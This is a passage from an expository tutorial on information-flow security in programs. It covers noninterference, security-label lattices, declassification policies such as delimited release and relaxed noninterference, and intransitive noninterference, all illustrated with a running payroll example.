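# Robust Declassification and the Four Dimensions of Declassification

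## Noninterference and why useful programs must release secrets

Information-flow security deals with what happens to data after a program has read it. Access control restricts who may open a file, but not what a program then does with the contents, so a program with a legitimate reason to read a salary file can still copy it into an email, by mistake or on purpose. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in their survey, *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, that encryption leaves the same gap, because it protects a message in transit but gives no assurance about what the receiving program does after decrypting it.

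Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to track information through a program from its inputs to its outputs. The strictest goal is that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders can observe. Most programs that do something useful with a secret don't meet this goal, because part of their job is to release some of it. This deliberate release is called declassification, and the hard problem is telling safe releases from unsafe ones.

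A payroll program holds the salaries of a company's three employees. Alice earns 30, Bob 50 and Carla 70 (in thousands a year). The program publishes the average salary, 50. Everyone agrees that it may release the average but not the individual salaries.

### Labels and the order in which data may flow

To track information, a programmer or analyst attaches a label to every variable, file and user. Denning (1976) formalized this idea in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Her model has a set of labels (she calls them security classes), a relation →, and an operator ⊕. A → B means that information labeled A may flow into a place labeled B, and A ⊕ B is the label of anything computed from data labeled A and data labeled B. The simplest version has two labels, public and secret, and forbids only flows from secret to public. Public data may move into a secret file, since that only restricts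 it further.

Denning argued that the meaning of → and ⊕ leaves little freedom in choosing them. If A → B and B → C hold, A → C must hold too, or a program could do in two steps (b := a, then c := b) what the policy forbids in one. Likewise, the label of a + b must be at least as restrictive as the label of a. Otherwise the policy might allow c := a + b while forbidding c := a, and a programmer could set b to zero to copy a into c. Requirements like these make the labels a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a lowest label above them both (their join, which ⊕ computes) and a highest label below them both. The lattice can have many more than two labels. Denning's examples include records that combine medical, financial and criminal information, and a database where names, salaries and name-salary pairs each have their own controls.

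The three salaries in the payroll program are secret, so their sum, 150, is secret too, and it stays secret when divided by the public number 3. The average has the same secrecy level as Carla's 70 because a join ignores how much of a secret survives a calculation. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) works through nearly the same case. Its sample program reads a hundred secret numbers, adds up those that a public flag selects, and writes the count, sum and average to a file. The paper's checker, designed to run inside a compiler, accepts the program only because the output file is also secret, and would reject it if the file were public.

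Secrecy labels don't show whether an attacker has influenced the data. Integrity labels mark data as trusted if no attacker can have influenced it, and as untrusted if an attacker may have created it. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Kenneth Biba, who wrote the MITRE report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), with observing that integrity is the mirror image of confidentiality. Confidentiality rules keep information from reaching the wrong destinations, while integrity rules keep out information from the wrong sources by forbidding flows from untrusted to trusted. The symmetry is imperfect because a program can also corrupt data by computing incorrectly, without any attacker, so trusted data can still be wrong.

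Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, pair the two kinds of label, giving four combinations. They assume an attacker who can read anything public and change anything untrusted.

| Label | Attacker's power over it | Payroll example | May flow into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | Read only | The number of employees | Anything |
| Public, untrusted | Read and change | A comment on the company's web page | Untrusted data, public or secret |
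| Secret, trusted | None | The salaries in the official file | Secret data, trusted or untrusted |
| Secret, untrusted | Change only | A salary correction typed into an online form | Secret, untrusted data only |

Public untrusted data and secret trusted data sit side by side in this order: neither may flow into the other.

### Comparing two runs

Labels are only annotations, so we need to define what it means for a program's behaviour to respect them. The standard definition is noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the term, modelling a computer system as a machine that accepts commands from users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting every command the first group ever gave would leave the second group's output unchanged. For example, suppose a file does not exist at the start,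 and the commands that create, write, modify and delete it do not interfere with a certain user. That user will always get the answer that there is no such file, whatever the others have done to it.

Work on programming languages uses a different version, which Sabelfeld and Myers trace to earlier work by Cohen. It compares two runs of one program. Choose two starting states, s₁ and s₂, with the same public values and any secret values whatever, and run the program C from each. The program satisfies noninterference if

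for all s₁ and s₂: s₁ ~ s₂ implies C(s₁) ≈ C(s₂),

where ~ means "has the same public values as" and ≈ means "looks the same to someone who can see only public things". Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, describe the difference between the versions as one of what needs protecting. In the event-based tradition it is the occurrence of a secret action. In the language-based tradition, which most work on declassification follows, it is the value of secret data. Nobody minds an outsider knowing that Carla has a salary.

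Noninterference is defined over pairs of runs, so observing a single run cannot show whether a program satisfies it. If the actual salaries average 50, a program that computes their average prints the same output as one that always prints 50, but only the program that always prints 50 satisfies noninterference.

Which runs ≈ treats as indistinguishable depends on what the observer can see. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a secret can leak without appearing in any output, through the program's running time, whether it ever stops, or how much power it draws. Power is a concern for smart cards because they draw it from a terminal that may be hostile. Myers and colleagues leave timing out of their definition and count a run that never finishes as indistinguishable from any other. A proof of noninterference therefore holds only for a stated observer, and a program that satisfies the definition may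 still leak secrets when it runs on real hardware.

### Leaks through branches and the program-counter label

The plainest way to break the payroll policy is one line long:

```
published := salary_carla
```

Run it with Carla's salary at 70 and again at 40, and the public variable ends up different. Checking labels is enough to catch this, because the line moves a secret value into a public place. Denning calls it an explicit flow. Now consider this program:

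```
published := 0
if salary_carla > 60 then published := 1
```

The program never copies a salary and assigns only the public constants 0 and 1, yet its result is 1 if Carla earns 70 and 0 if she earns 40. Denning calls this an implicit flow, in which information travels through the decision about which statement to execute. One run reveals only a yes or a no, but someone who can rerun the program with thresholds of their choice can determine any whole-number salary from 0 to 127 in seven runs.

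J. S. Fenton's remedy, which Denning describes, was to give a label to the program counter, the part of the machine that keeps track of which instruction comes next. The program-counter label, or pc, is the label of whatever decided that execution reached this point. When execution enters a branch, pc becomes the join of its old value and the label of the condition. When execution leaves the branch, pc goes back to what it was. An assignment v := e is then acceptable only if

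label(e) ⊕ pc → label(v).

Inside the branch on Carla's salary, pc is secret. The constant 1 is public, but the join of public and secret is secret, and a secret may not flow into `published`, so the check rejects the program. Restoring pc after the branch is safe in this kind of checker because execution reaches the next statement whichever way the test goes. If pc stayed secret, every later assignment would have to go to a secret variable, which Sabelfeld and Myers call label creep.

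Timing matters too, in the sense of when the check happens. One might let labels change as the program runs, raising a variable's label whenever something secret flows into it. Fenton found a short program that defeats this. Let a be the secret answer to "does Carla earn more than 60?", and let b and c start out public:

```
b := false
c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

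If a is true, the program skips the assignment to c, so c stays false and public. Because the test on c is then public, b becomes true without its label changing. If a is false, c becomes true and secret, the program skips the assignment to b, and b stays false and public. In both cases b finishes equal to a and carries a public label. The leak comes from a skipped assignment, so a monitor that reacts only to executed assignments cannot catch it. A compiler can, because it examines every branch, whether or not it is taken. With fixed labels, c must be secret from the start, so pc is secret at the assignment to b, and b must be secret too.

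Denning and Denning showed that no compile-time checker can accept exactly the programs that do not leak, because for a statement such as "if f(x) halts, then y := 0" it would have to solve the halting problem. Practical checkers therefore reject some safe programs. One example is "if x = 0 then, if x ≠ 0, y := z", which they reject when z may not flow to y, even though the inner assignment can never run. In return, a program that passes can be guaranteed to satisfy noninterference. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Volpano and colleagues with the first proof of such a guarantee, in the mid-1990s.

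The pc also has an integrity half. Myers and colleagues explain that an attacker may learn something when execution reaches a point where the pc is secret, and may have steered execution there if the pc is untrusted. For example, if the payroll program publishes its report only when a visitor to the web page has ticked a box, the publishing line runs under an untrusted pc. Robust declassification, the later requirement that attackers have no control over releases, is based on this integrity information.

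### Three programs that fail

Under noninterference, a program's public output can depend only on its public inputs. A payroll program that met this definition would publish the same figure even if every salary were zero, so one that publishes the average salary violates it. With salaries of 30, 50 and 70 it publishes 50, but if Carla's salary rises from 70 to 100, it publishes 60. Some changes don't affect the average (40, 50 and 60 also give 50), but the definition covers all pairs of runs with the same public inputs, so a single pair with different outputs is enough to violate it.

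A password check also violates noninterference, because changing the stored password while keeping the guess fixed can change the public answer. Sabelfeld and Sands note that even a rejected login reveals that the password is not the attempted one. For a four-digit code, that rules out only one of ten thousand possibilities, which is why such systems are tolerable and why many limit the number of attempts. Noninterference does not distinguish between releasing a small part of a secret and releasing all of it.

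Their third case is the sale of information. A shop keeps a file secret until the customer pays and then hands it over. Two runs with the same payment but different files give the customer different outputs, so the program violates noninterference by delivering what the customer paid for. Here the program releases the entire secret, and the release is proper because a condition, payment, has been met.

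Myers and colleagues conclude that noninterference is too strong in practice. Most of what a payroll program does with salaries ought to satisfy it, though, so the usual approach is to keep the rule and mark the exceptions. In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer were already worried about how people made exceptions. Designers of secure systems often relied on "trusted processes", components with permission to break the policy, and Goguen and Meseguer thought it needlessly dangerous to use them without limits on what they could do. They wanted a precise policy for each one, and meant their own framework to cover downgrading, an older word for declassification.

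They also explicitly set aside the problem of what people can infer from information they are entitled to have. In the payroll example, Alice knows that the average salary is 50 and her own is 30, so she can work out that Bob and Carla earn 120 between them. If Bob tells her his salary, she can work out Carla's.

### Declassification and endorsement

In a programming language the exception takes the form of an operator. With one, the payroll program reads:

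```
total := salary_alice + salary_bob + salary_carla
published := declassify(total / 3, public)
```

The variable `total` is secret and trusted, and `published` is public and trusted. Myers and colleagues define `declassify` as an identity function, so 50 goes in and 50 comes out with a lower confidentiality label. The rest of the program must still obey the flow rules, so a reviewer checking how salaries could escape can start where `declassify` appears.

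The operator itself does not stop a programmer from writing `declassify(salary_carla, public)`, and Myers and colleagues call such mechanisms inherently unsafe. The operator marks a release as intentional, but it does not ensure that the release is a good idea or that it reveals only what the programmer had in mind.

Endorsement is the counterpart of declassification for integrity. It deliberately raises the integrity label of untrusted data so that the program treats the data as trusted. Suppose Bob uses the online form to report that his salary should be 52. The figure is secret, and it is untrusted because anyone with Bob's login could have typed it. A clerk compares it with his contract, and the program then endorses it and writes it to the official file. As with declassification, only the label changes, so a program that endorsed a false figure without the clerk's check would write it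 to the file unchanged.

### What, who, where and when

Because `declassify` can release anything, the payroll program needs a policy for its use. The policy must specify, among other things, what may be released and who can influence the release. The program may release only the average, which rules out an "average" over a list containing only Carla. But suppose the list of employees to include comes from a field on the public web page. An attacker could enter only Carla's name, and the program would publish her salary, 70, as the average, even though nobody had changed the line that contains `declassify`.

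Where in the program a release happens also matters. The company may accept a release in the module that writes the annual report but object to one that a programmer left in the error log, even if both release the same 50. It may also matter when a release happens. The shop should release its file only after payment, and the company may want its average to stay secret until it closes the year's accounts.

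Sabelfeld and Sands later built a formal classification on these four questions, partly because a policy can answer one and leave the others unanswered. In their example, a shop may record at most four digits of a customer's credit card number for each purchase. This policy specifies what may be released but not who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them can request a different four each time and have all sixteen after four purchases.

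## 1977–2005: Policies on what may be released

Noninterference compares every pair of runs that start with the same public values, and the payroll program violates it because some pairs of salary lists have different averages. If the company has agreed to publish the average, a weaker policy can compare only lists with the same average and require them to produce the same output. Most policies on what a program may release limit the comparison in this way, and they differ mainly in how they specify which pairs to compare.

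### Sorting the secrets into groups

The idea goes back to Ellis Cohen, whose work also underlies the two-run version of noninterference. In *Information Transmission in Computational Systems*, Cohen (1977) started from the information-theoretic principle that a source can send information only if it can vary. He defined a variable b as strongly dependent on a variable a if two starting states that differ only in a can end with different values of b. On a 16-bit machine, `b := a` carries all 16 bits of a's variety to b. But if a always starts between 0 and 7, then `b := a div 20` (division that drops the remainder) carries nothing, because b always ends as 0.

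Cohen also used such restrictions to split a proof into cases. In a program that runs `if q then m := a` and then `if not q then b := m`, the second step does nothing when q is true and the first does nothing when q is false, so a never reaches b. He warned that the cases must not depend on the secret. With `if a then b := 0 else b := 1`, b is always 0 when a is true and always 1 when a is false, so b reveals a completely even though it doesn't vary within either case.

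Cohen's selective dependency, published in 1978, specifies what a program may reveal about a secret. A policy divides the possible secrets into groups and requires noninterference only within each group, so the program may reveal which group the secret is in and nothing more. Dividing the secrets is a good way to state what may leak, but it can't prove that nothing leaks, because checking each group separately doesn't detect whether the program reveals the group.

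Suppose a secret h is a whole number from 0 to 7, and the policy permits the release of its parity (whether it is even or odd). The groups are {0, 2, 4, 6} and {1, 3, 5, 7}. If P(m) is the public output when the secret is m, the program is secure if

for all m and n: m mod 2 = n mod 2 implies P(m) = P(n).

The program `published := h mod 2` passes, since it prints 0 for every even secret and 1 for every odd one. The program `published := h mod 4` fails because it prints different values for 1 and 3, which are both odd. A program that always prints 0 also passes, because the policy limits what a program may release but doesn't require it to release anything.

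Sabelfeld and Sands model what an attacker knows as a partition, which divides the possible values of h into groups. Someone who knows only the parity of h cannot tell 1 from 3, 5 or 7. All eight values are in one group for someone who knows nothing, and each value is in its own group for someone who knows h exactly. To check the parity policy, we assume that the attacker already knows the parity and show that running the program teaches them nothing else. Ordinary noninterference is the policy with a single group.

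We can also work backwards from a program by grouping all the secrets that lead to the same output, as *Algebraic Foundations* describes. This gives the partition an attacker could reconstruct by reasoning from outputs to inputs.

*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) calls each of these groups an observable. A guess at a four-digit code splits the ten thousand codes into the guess itself and the 9,999 others. The payroll program groups 30, 50 and 70 with 40, 50 and 60 and every other list that adds up to 150. A program obeys a policy if it never separates two secrets that the policy puts together.

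### Escape hatches

Cohen's approach needs someone to describe the groups mathematically, separately from the program. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, a second paper from 2003, took the groups from the program text instead. They call each expression inside a `declassify` an escape hatch, and two secrets belong to the same group if every escape hatch has the same value for both. A program C satisfies their condition, delimited release, if

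for all s₁ and s₂: if s₁ ~ s₂, and e(s₁) = e(s₂) for every escape hatch e, then C(s₁) ≈ C(s₂).

Here ~ (same public values) and ≈ (looks the same to the public) are the relations from the definition of noninterference. If the program has no escape hatches, the extra condition disappears, leaving noninterference. The payroll program has one hatch, the average. Salaries of 30, 50 and 70 have the same average as salaries of 40, 50 and 60, so they must produce the same output, and both produce 50. If Carla's salary rises to 100, the average rises from 50 to 60, and the definition does not restrict how the outputs for the old and new salaries may differ.

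The hatches are evaluated in the starting state, before the program has changed anything. 

Lux and Mantel (2009) compared several policies of this type and found that their meanings differ significantly despite their similar syntax, so this detail matters. It allows delimited release to catch the attacks below.

Unlike Cohen's groups, a hatch can also combine secret and public data. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example `declassify(h * l)`, where l is public. Anyone who sees the product and knows l can work out h, unless l is 0. The shop that sells a file could likewise use a hatch equal to the file if the customer has paid and to 0 otherwise. But because the policy comes from the program text, even a hatch in a line that never runs counts as permission.

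### Two laundering attacks

Laundering means misusing a permitted release to get out a secret it was not meant for. Here someone has added two lines to the payroll program:

```
salary_bob := salary_alice
salary_carla := salary_alice
published := declassify((salary_alice + salary_bob + salary_carla) / 3, public)
```

The last line still releases an average of three salaries, but all three are now Alice's, so the program publishes 30 instead of 50. A reviewer who looked only at `declassify` would miss this. The program violates delimited release because starting salaries of 30, 50 and 70 have the same average as 40, 50 and 60, so the outputs should match, but it publishes 30 in the first case and 40 in the second.

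Changing salaries before the release is not always an attack. *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice*, a set of lecture slides, includes a program that swaps two salaries and then publishes the average. The swap does not change the average, so the program satisfies delimited release.

The other attack uses an electronic wallet. The balance is secret, while the price of an item and the amount spent so far are public. An honest purchase looks like this:

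```
if declassify(wallet >= price, public) then
    wallet := wallet - price
    spent := spent + price
```

This reveals whether the customer can afford the item. With a price of 3, balances of 5 and 7 both give "yes" and both add 3 to `spent`, as delimited release requires. The attack puts the purchase in a loop and chooses the prices:

```
spent := 0
n := 3
while n > 0 do
    price := 2^(n-1)
    if declassify(wallet >= price, public) then
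        wallet := wallet - price
        spent := spent + price
    n := n - 1
```

For a three-bit balance (0 to 7), the prices are 4, 2 and 1. If the balance is 5, the loop runs as follows:

| Price | Balance before | Affordable? | Balance after | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | No | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 5 |

The answers yes, no, yes are the binary digits of 5 (101), and `spent` ends up equal to the secret balance. Each pass releases one bit, so a balance of n bits takes n passes. The definition rules out this loop because the hatch refers to the starting values. If the price starts at 4, the hatch gives "yes" for balances of both 5 and 6, but the loop ends with 5 spent in one run and 6 in the other.

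The same strictness affects legitimate programs. Suppose a program lets a customer try to buy two items at 3 each. Balances of 5 and 7 both cover one item, so the hatch has the same value for both at the start. After the first purchase the balances are 2 and 4, so only the richer customer can buy again, and `spent` ends at 3 or 6. The program violates delimited release unless the programmer adds a hatch that covers the second purchase, such as `wallet >= 2 * price`.

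Sabelfeld and Myers regard this as an advantage, because it forces programmers to be explicit about what they release. They give the example of a program that replaces h with its parity and then declassifies the answer to "is h equal to 1?". The hatch permits the public to learn whether h started as 1, but the program reveals whether h started odd. This violates the definition because starting values of 2 and 3 produce different outputs, even though neither is 1. Declassifying `parity(h)` directly releases the same information and satisfies the definition.

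To check programs automatically, Sabelfeld and Myers added one rule to the usual label checks: a program may not update a variable and then use it in an escape hatch. In a loop, the rule covers every variable that the body updates, since the body may run again. They proved that any program that passes satisfies delimited release. The check accepts the single purchase and the plain average, and rejects both attacks. It also rejects the harmless swap, because that program updates two salaries before averaging them.

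### Reversible functions, hashes and encryption

A partition records which secrets an observer could tell apart in principle, and ignores how hard it would be to do so. Suppose h is between 0 and 7 and the only escape hatch is 7 − h. No two secrets give the same result, so each is in a group of its own, exactly as if the hatch were h. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that this holds for every reversible function f, so the following program satisfies delimited release:

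```
published := declassify(f(h), public)
published := h
```

For 7 − h this does no harm, because anyone can do the subtraction. Encryption with a fixed key is also reversible, but in practice only someone with the key can reverse it. A company might therefore want to release an encrypted salary file, but under delimited release the hatch would also permit the program to publish the file unencrypted.

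Hash functions, which turn a password into a scrambled value that is hard to turn back, have nearly the same problem. Delimited release requires the program to behave the same way for all passwords that share a hash. If no other password has the same hash as the real one, this requirement doesn't restrict what the program does with the real password. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a program that satisfies the definition even though it releases the hash, tests whether the password is the only one with that hash, and if so publishes the password.

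This is a flaw in the definition more than in the checker. The label checks would reject both programs, because each copies a secret into a public variable outside any `declassify`. The password example still matters, because Sabelfeld and Myers used a hash as an escape hatch in their own model of password checking. They argued that the checking programs were safe because an attacker would have to guess the password and would be unlikely to succeed if there are many possible passwords. That argument depends on how much work guessing takes, which their definition does not measure.

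### Policies written as functions

Li and Zdancewic (2005), in *Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference*, used functions as labels. If a secret x is labeled with the function x mod 4, the program may release the remainder when x is divided by 4. A constant function reveals nothing about x, so it corresponds to the label secret, and the function that returns x itself corresponds to public. Other functions fall in between, and a label may contain several functions, so the lattice has many more than two levels.

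Labels change as the program computes. In one example, the policy permits a program to hash a secret, take the last 64 bits of the hash, and compare them with public data. After the program computes the hash, the label on the result permits only the remaining two steps. After it takes the 64 bits, the label permits only the comparison, whose result is public. If the program instead divides the hash by 3 and keeps the remainder, the remainder stays secret because no permitted procedure continues from there.

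Their security condition, relaxed noninterference, says that one can rewrite the program, by a fixed list of rules, into the form

f(n₁(σ₁), …, nₖ(σₖ)),

where each σ is a secret, each n is a function that its policy permits, and f contains no secrets. All the secrets then enter the computation through permitted functions. If the policies permit only constants, the secrets drop out altogether and the condition becomes ordinary noninterference.

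Li and Zdancewic also allowed a policy to name several secrets, which an average requires, as in (salary_alice + salary_bob + salary_carla) / 3. The checker records where values came from and what the program has done to them, so that it can confirm the three numbers are those three salaries. A program that adds Alice's salary three times doesn't match the policy.

Relaxed noninterference can also distinguish between releasing a secret and releasing the answers to equality tests on it. Suppose the policy for a password permits only the test "is the password equal to y?" for public values y. This program obeys it:

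```
guess := 0
while not (password = guess) do guess := guess + 1
published := guess
```

A program can use the password only in equality tests and still end by publishing it. Relaxed noninterference accepts such a program under a policy that permits equality tests, but it rejects `published := password`, which produces the same output. Partitions can't express this difference. The answers to all possible equality tests identify the password, so a policy that permits them puts each password in its own group, just like a policy that permits the password itself.

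The two programs differ in how long they take. Each failed test eliminates one candidate, so finding a number between 0 and 127 can take 127 tests, whereas the threshold tests on Carla's salary needed only seven. Each extra bit in the password doubles the number of candidates. Li and Zdancewic accept the loop because it would not finish in any useful time for a long random password.

The distinction depends on a deliberately limited list of rewriting rules. Li and Zdancewic note that if they had treated all programs with the same behaviour as equivalent, the password would be equivalent to the guessing loop, and a program could publish the password directly. However, the limited rules can also block releases that should be allowed. A policy that permits x mod 4 should also permit x mod 2, which can be computed from it, but a checker can accept x mod 2 only if its rules include the arithmetic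 that connects them.

Sabelfeld and Sands objected that it is unclear from the definition why these rules are the right ones, or what they guarantee in general. Peng Li suggested to them that the rules should preserve running time, so that no program could extract a secret faster than by using the policy functions openly. The published rules don't do this. For example, they allow a variable to be replaced with the expression that produced it, so a program that computes something once can be equivalent to one that computes it many times.

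### Counting bits

A simpler kind of policy limits how much a program releases without specifying which part. Cohen's 1977 definition covers only whether any information gets through, but partitions make the amount easy to estimate. If a program sorts the secrets into N groups, one run reveals at most log₂ N bits. A program that publishes only a secret's parity makes two groups, so it reveals at most one bit. A program that publishes a whole three-bit secret makes eight groups and reveals three bits.

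Counting groups gives the worst case. A guess at a four-digit code also makes two groups, but one of them contains 9,999 codes. If all codes are equally likely, the answer is nearly always "no", and an attacker learns about 0.0015 bits on average. Calculating the average requires the probability of each secret as well as the partition.

Sabelfeld and Sands describe "how much" as an abstraction of "what", and the abstraction loses a lot of detail. Releasing whether Carla's salary is odd reveals at most one bit, and so does releasing whether it exceeds 60, but Carla would probably mind the second release more. Li and Zdancewic argued that comparing amounts of information is often meaningless, which is partly why they ordered their policies by the functions they permit. Measuring the amount released is also hard to automate. In 2003, Sabelfeld and Myers knew of no compile-time analysis with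 reasonably permissive rules for loops. Small leaks add up in loops, as in the wallet attack, which releases only one bit per pass.

### Leaving the choice to an attacker

A policy can describe a release precisely without specifying who chooses which information is released. Delimited release accepts the payroll program that takes its list of employees from a public web page, even when an attacker has listed only Carla. The escape hatch is the average over the list. The definition compares only starting states that contain the same list, so if two of them also agree on the hatch, the program publishes the same number in both.

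Encryption raises the same difficulty. Li and Zdancewic considered a policy that lets a program release a secret once it has encrypted it with some key. An attacker could supply their own key and decrypt the result, so the policy has to name the key.

Some choices are harder to put into a policy. Suppose a program publishes either Bob's salary or Carla's, depending on a public setting:

```
if choice then published := declassify(salary_bob, public)
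else published := declassify(salary_carla, public)
```

Both salaries are escape hatches, so delimited release lets the program reveal both, and the company cannot specify that the program may reveal only one. Sabelfeld and Myers suggested extending the model with "either, but not both" policies. Sabelfeld and Sands thought that abstract noninterference, a related framework by Giacobazzi and Mastroeni, could already express such policies, but later withdrew the claim.

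Even with such a policy, an attacker who controls `choice` would decide whose salary the company publishes. Sabelfeld and Myers treated this as a separate problem and suggested combining delimited release with robust declassification, which restricts an attacker's influence over a release.

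## 1987–2005: Policies on where and when release may happen

A policy on what a program may release leaves open how the release takes place. Sabelfeld and Sands make this point with a small program. In payroll terms, it reads:

```
if true then published := total / 3
else published := declassify(total / 3, public)
```

The `declassify` never runs, and an ordinary assignment releases the average instead. Delimited release accepts the program because the public learns only the average. A company that wants every release to pass through one piece of code, so that it can review that code, needs a policy on where release happens.

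### Release through a downgrader

The oldest policies of this type treat a system as a set of domains (users, programs or security levels) and list which domain may pass information directly to which. In the standard example, H (high) holds the secrets, L (low) is the public, and D is a downgrader, a component that decides what to release. The policy permits H → D and D → L but not H → L, so secrets can reach the public only through D.

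Denning had argued that if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C. An intransitive policy deliberately drops that rule. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the example of a device that encrypts network traffic. Messages arrive unencrypted on its "red" side. Their bodies go through an encryption unit, while their headers go through a bypass because network switches must be able to read them. The "black" side recombines the two and sends them out. The policy is that information may get from red to black only through the encryption unit or the bypass. Rushby notes that specifying what those two components must do is a separate problem. A faulty bypass that let whole messages through would still comply with the policy.

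Goguen and Meseguer's original definition of noninterference, which deletes the actions of every domain that may not pass information to the observer, cannot express such a policy. Let the payroll office be H, the module that publishes the average D, and the company's web page L. Three things happen in order:

1. h₁: the office raises Carla's salary from 70 to 100.
2. d: the module publishes the average, which is now 60.
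3. h₂: the office raises Bob's salary from 50 to 80.

H may not pass information to L, so the definition deletes h₁ and h₂. The page must then look the same after all three actions as after d alone, when it would show 50. A page that shows 60 violates the definition, although the release went through D as intended. Rushby concluded that intransitive policies have no useful meaning under this definition. The only way to comply is to split D into two isolated halves, one that receives information from H and one that sends information to L.

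Rushby credits Haigh and Young (1987) with the first satisfactory solution, in *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT*. They worked at Honeywell on the Secure Ada Target, a design for a secure computer. They saw that whether an action may affect L depends on what happens after it, so a change by H may affect L only if D acts later.

Rushby's version of the definition goes through the actions from last to first and tracks the set of domains from which information could still reach the observer. The set starts with only the observer. If the policy lets an action's domain pass information directly to a domain in the set, we keep the action and add its domain to the set. Otherwise we delete the action.

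| Action, from last to first | Set so far | May the acting domain pass information into the set? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ (Bob's raise) | L | No, H → L is missing | Delete |
| d (publication) | L | Yes, D → L | Keep, and add D |
| h₁ (Carla's raise) | L, D | Yes, H → D | Keep, and add H |

What remains is h₁ d. This procedure is the intransitive purge, or ipurge. A system is secure if, for every domain u and all sequences of actions α and β,

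ipurge(α, u) = ipurge(β, u) implies that u sees the same after α as after β.

The web page must therefore look the same after h₁ d h₂ as after h₁ d, and may show 60 in both cases. A page that changed to 70 after Bob got his raise but before D acted again would violate the definition. If a policy is transitive, ipurge deletes the same actions as the original definition.

Nobody can test every sequence of actions, so Rushby proved a theorem that reduces the definition to conditions on single steps. For each domain, the person doing the proof chooses which states of the system count as looking the same to it. Three conditions must then hold:

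- If two states look the same to a domain, it gets the same outputs in both.
- An action by a domain that may not pass information to u does not change how the state looks to u.
- If two states look the same to u and also to the domain that acts, they still look the same to u afterwards.

Ordinary noninterference requires two states that look the same to the public to still look the same after any action. The third condition makes release possible by requiring this only if the states also look the same to the domain that acts. If the average visible to the publishing module is 50 in one state and 60 in the other, the web page may differ after the module acts.

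Haigh and Young also had a theorem of this kind, but Rushby argued that it was incorrect, and he checked his own proof by machine. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) mentions several large projects that have since verified intransitive policies in separation kernels, which are small operating-system cores that keep programs apart except where a policy connects them.

### A leak in the order of events

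Van der Meyden (2008) shows in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* that a system can satisfy the ipurge definition and still leak, an argument he had also published a year earlier. Suppose the company has a northern and a southern payroll office, H₁ and H₂. Each has its own publishing module, D₁ and D₂ respectively, and both modules write to the same web page. The policy is H₁ → D₁ → L and H₂ → D₂ → L.

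The northern office changes a salary (h₁), the southern office changes one (h₂), and then both modules publish (d₁ and d₂). Each change precedes a publication by its own module, so ipurge deletes nothing and leaves h₁ h₂ d₁ d₂. If the southern office goes first, ipurge leaves h₂ h₁ d₁ d₂. Because the two results differ, the definition allows the web page to differ too, and the public could find out which office acted first. The modules are the public's only permitted sources, but they could not work out the order even from their combined observations, because D₁ observes nothing about the southern office and D₂ observes nothing about the northern one.

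Van der Meyden's remedy, TA-security, keeps a separate record for each domain of the most it could know about past actions. All records start empty. When a domain v acts, and v may pass information to u, u's record becomes a triple made up of u's old record, v's record and the new action. Otherwise u's record stays as it was. In the example, D₁'s record contains only h₁ and D₂'s contains only h₂, whichever came first. After both modules publish, L's record is

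((ε, (ε, ε, h₁), d₁), (ε, ε, h₂), d₂),

where ε is an empty record. It is the same for both orders. TA-security requires that a domain see the same thing whenever its record is the same, so a page that reveals the order fails.

TA-security still lets a domain pass on information it has not seen, much as someone can forward an email attachment without opening it. *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) describes a small machine in which D's action reveals to L whether H has acted before, but D never finds out. This is a problem for a downgrader, whose job is to decide what to release. A stricter definition, TO-security, therefore limits what a domain can pass on to what it has observed. TO-security implies TA-security, which implies the ipurge definition, but neither implication holds in reverse.

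In 1999, Roscoe and Goldsmith proposed alternatives to Haigh and Young's definition after failing to reason about the downgrader policy with it. In the same comparison, van der Meyden found that one of these alternatives, translated into his model, is the original noninterference definition, which prevents D from passing on anything about H.

Although Rushby's definition allows the ordering leak, the leak matters less in practice because proving a system secure with his three conditions rules it out. Van der Meyden states in the lecture slides *Applications to Security* that these conditions correspond exactly to TA-security, provided the system's states record its whole history.

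### Levels and lines of code

Intransitive noninterference restricts which domains or levels information may pass between. Sabelfeld and Sands call this level locality. A programmer may also want to allow release only at particular lines of a program, which Sabelfeld and Sands call code locality. The payroll company might want both, so that nothing is released to the error log and every release to the annual report happens on a line that a reviewer can find.

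Mantel and Sands brought the two together in *Controlled Declassification based on Intransitive Noninterference* (2004). Their policies combine the usual order of levels with a separate list of exceptions, and a program may use an exception only in an assignment written in square brackets. Suppose that report and log are two separate levels below payroll, and the only exception leads from payroll to report:

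```
[report := total / 3]       accepted
report := total / 3         rejected, no brackets
[log := total / 3]          rejected, no exception leads to log
[report := salary_carla]    accepted
```

Mantel and Sands control the place of a release and leave its content open, so Carla's salary gets through.

Their definition compares two runs step by step, starting from states that look the same to some observer. After an ordinary step, the states must still look the same. After a bracketed step, they may differ, but only to observers who may see the level the exception leads to, and only because of data at the level it leads from. The rest of the two programs must then pass the same test from every pair of states that look alike, including pairs the program could never have reached.

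Because of this fresh start, a release gives no permission for later steps. Consider a program that publishes the average twice, with brackets only the first time:

```
[report := total / 3]
report := total / 3
```

Delimited release would accept the program if the average were an escape hatch, because readers learn nothing new from the second line. Mantel and Sands reject it because the second line, taken alone, is an unmarked release.

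Almeida Matos and Boudol concentrated on code locality. Their condition, non-disclosure, comes with a construct `flow F in M`, which adds the flows F to the policy while the code M runs:

```
flow payroll → report in
    report := total / 3
```

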